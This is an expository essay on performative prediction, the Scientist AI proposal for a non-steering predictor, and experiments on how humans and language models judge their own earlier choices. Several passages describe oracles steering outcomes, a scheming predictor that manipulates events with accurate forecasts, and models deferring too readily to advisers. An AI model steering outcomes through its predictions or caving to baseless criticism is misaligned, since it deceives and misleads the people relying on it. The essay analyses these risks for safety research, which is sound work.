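According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself, because people would act on it. Three economists answered him in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, distinguished private predictions, which have no influence, from public ones, which can alter events. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the expected winner or the expected loser. All three concluded that a public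 prediction can still come true.

At least one accurate public forecast exists if the chance of the event changes without sudden jumps as the announced chance changes. Let R(p) be the chance of the event when the forecaster announces a chance of p. The forecast is accurate if R(p) = p, and such a p is called a *fixed point*. R(0) can't be less than 0 and R(1) can't be more than 1, so R(p) − p is zero or above at p = 0 and zero or below at p = 1. Since R has no jumps, R(p) − p must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

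If the probability of an event jumps when the announced forecast passes some threshold, there may be no forecast that would be accurate once announced. Suppose the government rescues any bank whose announced risk of a run is at least 50%, which cuts that risk to 10%, while other banks have a 70% risk. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high.

There may also be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank for which

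R(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

The part after the first p is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three forecasts are accurate. Suppose a newspaper covers a series of such banks, and each month announces the risk that its last forecast produced. Its forecasts will move towards 10% if it starts below 60%, and towards 90% if it starts above. Two newspapers that began with forecasts of 55% and 65% would end up far apart, and each would have plenty of evidence that it was right.

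### Stable predictions and the best score

The modern theory comes from machine learning. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a lender thinks an applicant is likely to default, so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Programmers normally look for the model with the smallest average error, or *loss*, on a fixed set of data. Here the data depend on which model people use. Write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model θ. Perdomo and colleagues define two standards:

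- θ is *performatively stable* if no other model has a smaller average loss on D(θ).
- θ is *performatively optimal* if its average loss on D(θ) is at least as small as the loss that any other model θ′ would have on D(θ′).

A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data would leave it unchanged. In the bank example, the three accurate forecasts are stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because no other model fits the resulting data better, even if another would have had a smaller loss once in use. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model from any starting point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss meets certain conditions. When the forecast is near 60%, the bank's customers respond too strongly for this result to apply.

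A performatively optimal forecast has the smallest average loss but may be dishonest. Count a run as 1 and no run as 0, and let the newspaper's loss be the squared difference between its forecast and the result. Its average loss is then 0.09 if it announces 10% or 90%, and 0.24 if it announces 60%. If it announces that a run is certain, the actual chance rises to 94.6%, so the forecast is wrong, but the average loss falls to 0.054, the lowest any forecast can achieve. A newspaper that cared only about minimizing this loss would exaggerate the danger and almost guarantee a run.

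A forecaster that can influence an event has an incentive to make it more certain, because part of the forecaster's loss comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. Changing the scoring method doesn't generally remove the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every method under which honest forecasts would score best if forecasts had no effects, there are cases where only one forecast is accurate and a different one gets a better expected score. If an event has only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, they can design a score that makes the best-scoring forecast almost honest, but they prove that this is impossible for more than two outcomes.

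*Underspecification of Oracle AI* applies this worry to an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. Life is fairly chaotic, so the easiest worlds to predict might be ones in which everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile machine. To bring that about, an oracle would need far more influence than a newspaper, and its training would have to reward it for the effects of its answers. Training can avoid that reward. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods, including repeated retraining, lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts, because each update treats the latest data as given. But in the bank example, this rules out only the exaggerated forecast and still allows either 10% or 90%.

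### The Scientist AI proposal

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the research organisation LawZero want to build Scientist AI, a powerful system that predicts without trying to steer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as a system that forms causal theories to explain what it has observed and uses them to give the probabilities of answers to questions.

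The proposal depends on the account of agency in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which divides agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of actions available to a system, and goal-directedness. By its definition, an agent is goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when the two are otherwise equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to sort pictures by matching its probabilities to the data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers artificially double the weight on one category. Similarly, a newspaper that leans towards 5% because it wants the bank to survive has added a preference that doesn't come from the evidence.

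*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the fullest statement of the design. A central component, the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement is to be true. It is meant to match the probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner would reach from a fixed body of data and a prior favouring simple causal models, so it resembles Solomonoff induction applied to statements in ordinary language. It keeps no memory of earlier questions, so its past answers can't influence its next one unless someone includes them in the question.

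Bengio and colleagues hope to keep the Predictor disinterested in two ways. One is to label the training data by source. If a website says the Earth is flat, the data record only that the website said so, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. It should then treat people's expressions of their goals as evidence about those people, not as something to imitate.

The other is *consequence-invariance*, which means that training never rewards or selects a Predictor for the effects of its predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result correctly. He can forecast that Brazil will lose and then play badly. The Predictor would gain nothing by doing this, because training compares its answers only with data that already exist. It still learns to forecast the effects of forecasts,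 by answering questions such as "If the newspaper announced 90%, how likely would a run be?"

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Suppose two possible futures are mirror images under the prior, meaning that swapping them would change neither the past nor any prior probability. A consequence-invariant Predictor's answers about them must then be mirror images too. In their example, a marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor forecasts a chance of a rightward step between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. A scheming Predictor could steer the marker toward position 5 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it was to the right, and every forecast would be accurate.

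The symmetry condition prevents this. If the Predictor announces a 75% chance of a step right at position 2, it must announce a 75% chance of a step left at position −2, which takes the marker away from 5. But it could still draw the marker towards 0 from both sides, because that pattern is symmetric. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world contains, which they do not analyse.

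### Who chooses between accurate forecasts

Consequence-invariance doesn't determine which accurate forecast the newspaper should publish. In the Scientist AI design, the Predictor does not make that choice. A separate program called the Scaffold looks for a figure q that satisfies

q = the Predictor's probability of a run, given that the system publishes q.

With the original figures, both 5% and 90% pass. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a system could choose between such predictions without regard to consequences, for example by picking the least committal prediction about the future. If that means the figure closer to even odds, the system would announce 90% and probably ruin the bank.

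Bengio and colleagues instead allow the Scaffold to choose the forecast with the lower predicted chance of a harm its designers have specified. If they had listed bank runs as a harm, the Scaffold would announce 5%. It can also withhold an answer if publishing it would raise the risk of harm too far above the risk from saying nothing. The Scaffold then chooses between outcomes, though by rules that people can read and check. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't. A later account of the design, *AI Safety* (2026), also places agency in the scaffold, which receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions.

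The case for the Predictor's safety is so far mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar losses, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards those errors. But nobody can calculate either number directly, and the theorem assumes that C has a limit. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several Predictors influencing one another.

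### Whether an adviser is an agent

Readers of a forum summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* disagreed about whether a system that only predicts would avoid being an agent. One argued that it becomes an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice. On this view, it makes little difference whether the system operates a robot itself or tells an obedient engineer what code to put into the robot.

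Another reader replied that powerful agents are dangerous because they choose outputs to cause certain outcomes, and adjust those outputs if people try to prevent the outcomes. An oracle's outputs depend on what is true, not on what people will do with them. Suppose the ministry asks whether the rock under its dam is cracked, and the evidence suggests a 30% chance. An honest oracle answers 30%, whether that will lead the ministry to build or to cancel. An adviser that wants the dam built says whatever will get it built. If it learned that the ministry would do the opposite of what it advised, it would exaggerate the danger.

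This difference is real and remains even if the ministry follows both advisers without question. But the forecast doesn't affect the rock, just as it doesn't affect the iceberg. The distinction is weakest for self-fulfilling predictions, which the reader who drew it set aside. If forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate, something other than accuracy has to determine which one the forecaster gives.

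Abram Demski, who helped to introduce the idea of embedded agency, doubts that anyone has a good definition of a "purely epistemic" system, one concerned only with what is true. Another researcher proposed that a system is purely epistemic if its updates depend on whether things are true, not on whether they are good. Demski answered that this doesn't rule out a system that learns to use its predictions as actions. Such a system might stand up because it expects to, or stay seated because it expects to. Either prediction would come true, so checking predictions against the facts can't discourage this. The same would be true of Price's imagined mind, whose predictions move its body although it never chooses.

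Demski suggested a stricter definition, under which no part of the system optimises for anything except accuracy. Accuracy here means fitting beliefs to the world while ignoring any effect the beliefs have on it. He didn't recommend building such a system, because if many people trusted it, it could produce harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. He would prefer a system that shows its users when each of several predictions would come true if made, and leaves important choices to them. The other researcher agreed that something should select among such predictions, and added that this needn't reduce accuracy, since they would all be equally accurate.

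Both sides of the forum dispute seem partly right. A Predictor that picks between 5% and 90% by tossing a coin has no preference between outcomes, so it isn't goal-directed in Fornasiere and colleagues' sense. Yet the toss decides whether the bank is likely to fail. Even a system without aims will therefore affect what happens if people listen to it, and someone has to take responsibility for which effect it has.

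### Learning from a world that past forecasts have shaped

In the Scientist AI design, the effects of a forecast can't influence the training run that produced it, but they can enter the data for a later run. The next Predictor may therefore learn about a world that the previous Predictor's forecasts helped to change.

Suppose a newspaper has always announced a 90% risk of a bank run, and its archive records a long series of runs. Banks could be fragile, or the forecasts could have caused the runs. A model that ignored the forecasts would conclude that banks are fragile. A model that included them could consider both explanations, but the archive can't show what would have happened after a low forecast, because the newspaper never published one. The newspaper is in the same position as Cautious at door A, although it has only made predictions. The Scientist AI wouldn't try a different forecast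 to find out either. Fornasiere and colleagues say that when two theories fit all past observations, it averages over them and has no drive to run an experiment.

Some systems do forget their starting point. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video, and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. Suppose watch time is 0.1 times a video's quality plus 0.9 times the platform's own prediction. Each time the platform retrains, its new prediction is

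new prediction = 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × old prediction.

If two platforms start with different predictions, the gap between them shrinks by a tenth each round, so about 0.5% of it remains after 50 rounds. Both end up predicting quality exactly, although quality accounted for only a tenth of the effect. Hardt calls quality the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. If the platform's influence is stronger, plain retraining may never converge, but he proves that limiting the size of the predictions can still recover the stable signal up to a constant factor.

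This works well because predictions have the same influence on every video. Suppose instead that the platform's prediction counts for 0.9 with one video and 0.5 with another that is equally good. Retraining settles on a prediction of 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1 times quality for the first video and 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 times quality for the second. Both predictions are accurate, and neither depends on where the platform started, but anyone who used them to measure quality would think the first video was five times as good.

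Hardt shows that two successive rounds of retraining are enough to work out how strongly predictions affect outcomes and separate that effect from the stable signal, provided the effect stays constant and the predictions change between rounds. Once a platform's predictions have stopped changing, retraining gives no more information about the effect, and the platform would have to change its predictions deliberately to measure it.

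Language models face a similar problem when they learn from text that earlier models wrote. In Hardt's analysis, if a tenth of the training text in each round is fresh human writing and the latest model wrote the rest, the difference between the model and human writing shrinks by a tenth per round. With no fresh writing, the model reproduces itself, including its errors. If developers also keep all the old text and add new text in the same proportions, progress is far slower, and halving the remaining difference eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. These results assume unlimited data in every round. With limited samples, a model that trains repeatedly on generated text can lose rare words and ideas.

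A model can therefore remain objective about things its predictions don't affect, and may become independent of its starting point if enough of its data come from outside its influence. The two newspapers that began with forecasts of 55% and 65% don't have enough such data. If a new editor took over either newspaper's archive and method, the forecasts would stay the same, so each newspaper is history-independent. But the archives differ because of what the newspapers once published. An editor who wanted to know how the bank's customers would react to a different forecast would need to see both archives.

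## Experiments and records on judging one's own earlier choices

Researchers can test how much an agent's history affects its judgments by giving the same decision to two groups of people, one that made an earlier choice and one that inherited it. If the groups decide differently on average, making the earlier choice has affected them. The test is hard to run well because people tend to choose what they already favour, so someone who stands by an earlier choice may still hold the opinion that led to it.

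### Investing again after a failure

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Barry Staw, who studied behaviour in organisations, asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company with falling profits. About half the students chose which of the company's two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products, should get an extra $10 million for research and development. The others learned that someone else had already chosen.

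The story then jumped ahead five years. Some students saw that the chosen division had recovered while the other had got worse, and some saw the reverse. Everyone then had $20 million to split between the two divisions.

Students who had chosen a division that went on to do badly gave it 64.8% of the money, or about $13 million. Students whose choice had done well gave it 46%, or about $9 million. These percentages come from *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993). When the division had done badly, students who had inherited the choice gave it much less than those who had made it themselves. After a success, it made no clear difference who had chosen. The tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for it is now called *escalation of commitment*. Staw explained it as people trying to justify their first decision by making it turn out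 well.

But the students who chose a division presumably thought it had better prospects, and many may still have thought so five fictional years later. The students who inherited a choice had no such reason to agree with it. This could produce a difference between the groups even if nobody felt a need to justify the choice. The difference should then also appear after a success, but Staw found a clear difference only after a failure. So the students' prior opinions probably don't explain the whole result.

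Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the case materials didn't contain enough information to show which division was the better investment, so a sensible person could have defended either. The experiment can therefore show that responsibility affected the students' decisions, but not which group decided better. The students who weren't responsible for the earlier choice may have given up on the failing division too easily.

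Some later studies have reproduced the result and others have not. Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's materials but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, those whose first choice had done badly gave it an average of 54.1% of the new money, and those whose choice had done well gave it about 55%. The experiments cast doubt on the idea that failure makes people invest more, but they don't compare people who made the first choice with people who inherited it, because all of the students had made it themselves.

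Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) did make that comparison in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, using a Polish translation of Staw's case and analysing the answers of another 365 people. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better, and it made almost no difference whether they or someone else had made the first choice. Only 40 people divided the money equally, so most participants seem to have paid some attention to the figures.

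This is good evidence that the effect is less reliable than Staw's result suggests, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Only about half the participants saw a choice fail, and those are the people in whom Staw found the effect. Białek and colleagues also left out a step in which Staw's students wrote down reasons for their first choice. They had a good reason, since writing something down also helps people remember it, but defending a decision in writing may be part of what commits people to it.

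*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports that a preregistered replication partly supported Staw's findings. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the Polish experiment as a failure and a 2022 experiment by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. Białek and colleagues mention another study in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not. Responsibility for a failed choice seems to affect some people in some settings, but nobody has yet worked out which settings.

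The comparison with an inheritor also misses any error that both people make. Białek and colleagues describe Christopher Olivola's work on what he calls the *interpersonal sunk-cost effect*. People were more likely to go on eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it. Someone who treats other people's sunk costs this way would handle an inherited project exactly as they would their own, so they would look history-independent even though sunk costs still affected their decision.

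People who stay with a failing project may also gain other people's trust. In experiments with 3,888 participants, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021, *Staying the course*) found that observers saw those who persisted as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money. This supports Doody's suggestion that people want to look like good teammates. It also makes a difference between a chooser and an inheritor harder to interpret, because the chooser may see that the project is failing and carry on to keep other people's trust.

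### Liking what one has chosen

A choice can also change a person's aims, as when the manager came to love her dam. If people generally come to like what they choose, such changes will be common.

The American psychologist Jack Brehm tested whether choosing between items changes how people rate them in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). He asked women students to rate household items such as a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio. Each student then chose one of two items to keep and rated everything again. On average, students rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, especially when they had first rated the two almost equally. For the next fifty years, psychologists treated this widening gap as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

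In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the gap could widen even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a student likes the radio at 6 out of 8 and the toaster at 5, but her first ratings are slightly off and both come out at 5.5. The experimenter offers her a choice between them because they look equal, and she takes the radio, which she likes more. If her second ratings are accurate, they are 6 and 5, a gap of one point. Under Brehm's method, that gap would count as an effect of choosing, although she likes both articles as much as before.

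It is a mistake to treat a choice as unrelated to what the person already liked, because the choice gives the experimenter information about her preferences that the first ratings missed. Chen and Risen demonstrated the problem by having people rate everything twice before choosing. The gap between the article they would later choose and the one they would later reject still widened from the first rating to the second, even though they had not yet made a choice that could cause it.

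To correct for this, researchers can measure how much the gap widens in people who choose after the first rating but before the second, and subtract how much it widens in people who choose after both. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined the results of studies that avoided the problem and still found an effect of about 0.4 of a standard deviation. So choosing does seem to change what people like, but only modestly.

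Another way to avoid the problem is to make sure the choice can't reflect a preference. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names would flash up too quickly to read. No names actually appeared, so the choice was arbitrary. People still rated a destination more highly after they believed they had chosen it, but not when a computer made the choice.

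This experiment is close to an ideal comparison between one's own choice and someone else's. The same person gets the same kind of holiday, with no better information about it, and only the apparent chooser differs. The participants had nothing to defend, since they had never seen the options. An agent's aims can therefore depend on its past choices even when it has no failure to explain away.

But a modest change in liking would usually matter only when the options were already close. It might lead someone to keep a toaster rather than swap it for an equally good radio, but it's much less likely to make them prefer a clearly worse project. These experiments also mostly involve small choices and measure liking within about an hour, so they provide little evidence about people who have spent ten years on a project.

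### Replacing the person in charge

Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross advised organisations to give later decisions about a project to someone who hadn't started it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this advice in a working organisation, whereas most earlier evidence had come from students. They found conditional support for it, but none for a second recommendation, to reduce the risk of project failure. Armstrong and colleagues note that the people in this study showed no general tendency to put more money into failing projects, possibly because they were making a familiar kind of decision.

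When a borrower seems unlikely to repay, the bank is supposed to set money aside for the loss and later write the loan off. The managers who approved the loan may be slow to do either. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Barsade and Koput followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that banks with more turnover among senior managers went on to set aside more money for bad loans and write more of them off.

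This result fits the idea that people find it hard to admit that their own loans have failed, and it comes from real decisions with a lot of money at stake. But the managers weren't replaced at random. A bank with many bad loans is more likely to lose its managers, and would have more losses to report whoever was in charge. The new managers also had an incentive to recognise every possible loss in their first year, because people would blame their predecessors and later years would look better by comparison. Some of the difference may therefore come from newcomers who were too pessimistic.

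Rotating staff on a fixed schedule avoids part of this problem, because the timing doesn't depend on how the loans are doing. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2010), Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini studied a bank in Argentina that usually moved loan officers to new clients after three years. As the move approached, the officers' risk ratings of their borrowers became less favourable on average and better at predicting which borrowers would fail to repay.

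The officers improved before anyone replaced them. They knew that a successor would soon look at the same borrowers, and that they would look bad if the successor was the first to report a problem. The prospect of a successor could not have helped if attachment to their own loans had completely blinded them, so at least some of them must have been able to see the problems already, or to find them if they looked. Much of the dependence on history in this bank seems to have been in what the officers reported, and a change in incentives was enough to reduce it.

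Newcomers also know less. A loan officer who has visited a factory for three years may notice that the owner has stopped meeting her eye, but her successor might not learn this from the file. Auditing offers some evidence that this kind of knowledge matters. Carcello and Nagy's *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004), which studied companies that had published fraudulent accounts, found that fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client. It found no sign that fraud was more likely after a long relationship, although some regulators have wanted companies to change auditors regularly so that auditors don't become too close to the people they check.

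A new decision-maker has no past decision to defend, but also has different information, different incentives and perhaps a different view of the business. If the new person decides better, an organisation may not care why. But these records provide only suggestive evidence about whether having made the earlier choice affected the predecessor's judgement. A clean test would compare how the same person, with the same knowledge, would judge the choice if they had made it and if they had not.

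### The same model with and without its own answer

Researchers can come much closer to that test with a language model. Without a separate memory, the model retains nothing from an earlier exchange except what appears in its prompt. An experimenter can ask it a question, record the answer, and then ask again with that answer visible or hidden. Both conditions use the same model and the same first answer, so the comparison avoids the problem that Chen and Risen found.

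Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. They asked it 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers.

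A second prompt gave the model advice and asked for a final answer. The researchers had made up the advice but attributed it to another language model. It agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank, and the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The prompt showed the model's first answer in half the cases and replaced it with the letters "xx" in the other half.

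Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 85% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. When the advice was blank, it changed some hidden answers but no visible ones. Seeing its first answer also raised Gemma's confidence to an average of 21 percentage points above the ideal level, although it had learned nothing new about the city. When the answer was hidden and there was no advice, its confidence was almost exactly ideal.

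Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the first answer had come from another model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the first answer was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is a very clean comparison between a chooser and an inheritor, since only the stated source of the answer was different.

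Gemma probably had no good reason to give its own answer more weight. It could work out that answer again from the same knowledge, so seeing it gave it almost no new information, while another model's answer might draw on knowledge that Gemma lacked. If the visible answer mattered only as evidence, it should have had more influence when it came from another model.

The researchers also tested two simpler explanations. The first is that the model copies whatever answer is in the prompt. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, and replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so its response still depended on the question. The second is that text in the prompt has more influence than knowledge from training. They invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the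 prompt, so that the model needed no outside knowledge. It still changed its answer only 17.2% of the time when its first answer was visible, compared with 33.2% when it was hidden.

The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck more closely to answers they could see. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models may behave differently, and the size of the effect in Gemma may not be typical of language models.

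### When hiding the record makes judgement worse

With blank advice, Gemma judges better when it can't see its earlier answer. But when an adviser disagrees, hiding that answer exposes a different error.

Suppose a model is confident to degree p in its first answer, and an adviser with accuracy a prefers the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in the first answer should become

p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

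If p is 80% and a is 60%, the result is about 73%, so the model should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if it was less confident in its own answer than the adviser is accurate. Kumaran and colleagues measured the confidence below which Gemma actually switched more than half the time, with its first answer hidden:

| Adviser's accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
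|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Unless it was more than 77% confident, Gemma usually gave way to an adviser who was right only half the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two answers. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, it revised its confidence about two and a half times as much as it should have when the adviser disagreed, but by almost exactly the right amount when the adviser agreed. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential.

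When an adviser disagreed with Gemma's first answer, the model's confidence in that answer ended up on average 30 percentage points too low if the answer was hidden from it, but only about 9 points too high if the answer was visible. Gemma gave too much weight to both its own earlier answer and criticism. These errors partly cancelled out when it could see the answer, so hiding the answer made its confidence less accurate.

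The same could happen with people. A manager who is too stubborn about her own projects and too easily swayed by the last person she spoke to might make better decisions than a successor with only the second fault. Making an agent more independent of its history can therefore make it less accurate.

Gemma's first answer also doesn't change where a city is, and it has no consequences that the model must deal with later. The experiment shows that a system's record can influence its judgement of plain facts, but it doesn't test how a system judges a situation that its own earlier choice has changed.

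### Sunk costs and long conversations

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's investment case to o4-mini, another OpenAI model. In half of 2,000 trials, the model chose where to invest the first $10 million. In the other half, it played a newly hired executive who inherited a predecessor's choice. In both halves, it then divided $20 million between the divisions, as the students had. The table shows how much, on average, it gave the division that had received the first investment.

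| First investment | Model chose it | Model inherited it |
|---|---|---|
| Did badly | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Did well | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

How much the model gave a division depended heavily on how the division had done and very little on who had chosen it. After a failure, the model gave its own choice slightly less than an inherited one, which is the opposite of what Staw found. The small difference after a success could be due to chance.

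The two versions differed in more than who had made the earlier choice. Barkett and colleagues told the responsible model, but not the inheriting one, that senior managers were watching it and that its job depended on sound judgement. The warning may have made the responsible model more careful, which could account for the extra half a million dollars it withdrew. Staw's case is also a textbook example of a famous mistake, so o4-mini may well have learned from its training data what a sensible person is supposed to do.

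More elaborate versions gave very different results. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals over three rounds of messages, they escalated in 99.2% of trials. When one copy was in charge and the other only advised it, the rate was 46.2%. Both arrangements involved the same number of messages, so the length of the discussion alone doesn't explain the difference. Two equals may find it easier to agree on continuing than on whose plan to drop, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

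In another version, the prompt cast the model as a finance executive who had championed one division for more than twenty years. The division was now in decline, and the executive's stock options depended on it. The executive was also getting divorced and paying for a child's education. The model allocated an average of 68.95% of a $50 million investment to this division.

The model had never championed anything. Its twenty years existed only as a few sentences in a prompt, so it resembled the copy of the manager who came into existence with apparent memories of a career. Its behaviour changed greatly when the prompt described this past. But the description also gave the executive stock options, and therefore a financial interest in the failing division. A newcomer without them would have had different aims. Barkett and colleagues didn't run that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the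 effect came from the invented history and how much from the financial interest.

*CogBias* (2026), a paper on cognitive biases in language models, reports that Malberg and colleagues (2024) found models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even when stopping had a higher expected value. This is the opposite of the result in the simple version of Staw's case. A small change in the wording, the model or its assigned role may be enough to produce or remove the bias, as seems to be true of people.

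Models are also more likely to depend on their history in ordinary use than in a single question, because a chat normally keeps all of the model's earlier answers in its input. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave models the same tasks either in one message or in pieces over several. Performance was 39% lower on average when the tasks came in pieces. The models often guessed at a full solution before they had all the information, then relied too much on that guess when the rest arrived.

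When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, performance was nearly as good as with the original wording, so the trouble came from how the conversation unfolded, not from the pieces themselves. Two conversations could contain the same instructions and end with different answers because the model had said different things along the way. Unlike Kumaran and colleagues, Laban and colleagues didn't attribute the early guesses to another model, so they can't rule out that any misleading draft would have done the same damage, whoever wrote it.

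### How far the dependence can be removed

A user can remove a model's record with almost no effort by starting a new conversation. But, like a new loan officer, the model then lacks whatever had been established before. If it had spent an hour finding out that a piece of software fails on Tuesdays, the user would want to keep that finding. A summary can carry the finding over without the earlier conclusion. Alternatively, the experiment with Gemma suggests that the user could keep the conclusion but attribute it to someone else.

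Both methods work by withholding information from the agent. An objective agent wouldn't need this protection, because it could see its whole record, know the record was its own, and still give each item the weight it deserves as evidence. Gemma fails that test on questions about latitudes. The Polish participants as a group and o4-mini both come close to passing it in the simplest version of Staw's case.

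A group can pass a test of objectivity even if none of its members would. Suppose half the people in an experiment give their own failed choice $2 million more than they would give an inherited one, because they want to prove themselves right. The other half give it $2 million less, because they are ashamed of it. The average difference is zero, even though everyone's decision depends on whether they made the original choice. This is hard to detect in people, because the same person can't both make a choice and come to it fresh, but an experimenter can run a model through both versions of each trial and compare each pair of results.

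Each test covers only particular decisions. A model that judges an investment the same way whoever made it may still defend code it wrote, and a banker who is honest about her loans may be stubborn about staff she has hired. Evidence that an agent's judgments depend on its history in one setting shows that this agent is not fully objective, but even many such findings would not show that an objective agent is impossible.

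The experiments also depend on decisions about what to hold fixed. If a woman prefers a holiday because she believes she chose it, she now has a different aim from someone who made no choice, and she can act on it without violating history-independence. A psychologist can measure how much her rating rose, but cannot tell from the rating whether the increase is a new aim that she may act on or a distortion that she should correct. Similarly, even if an experiment showed that people keep promises they made themselves more often than promises they inherited from a predecessor, philosophers would still disagree about whether those people had made a mistake.
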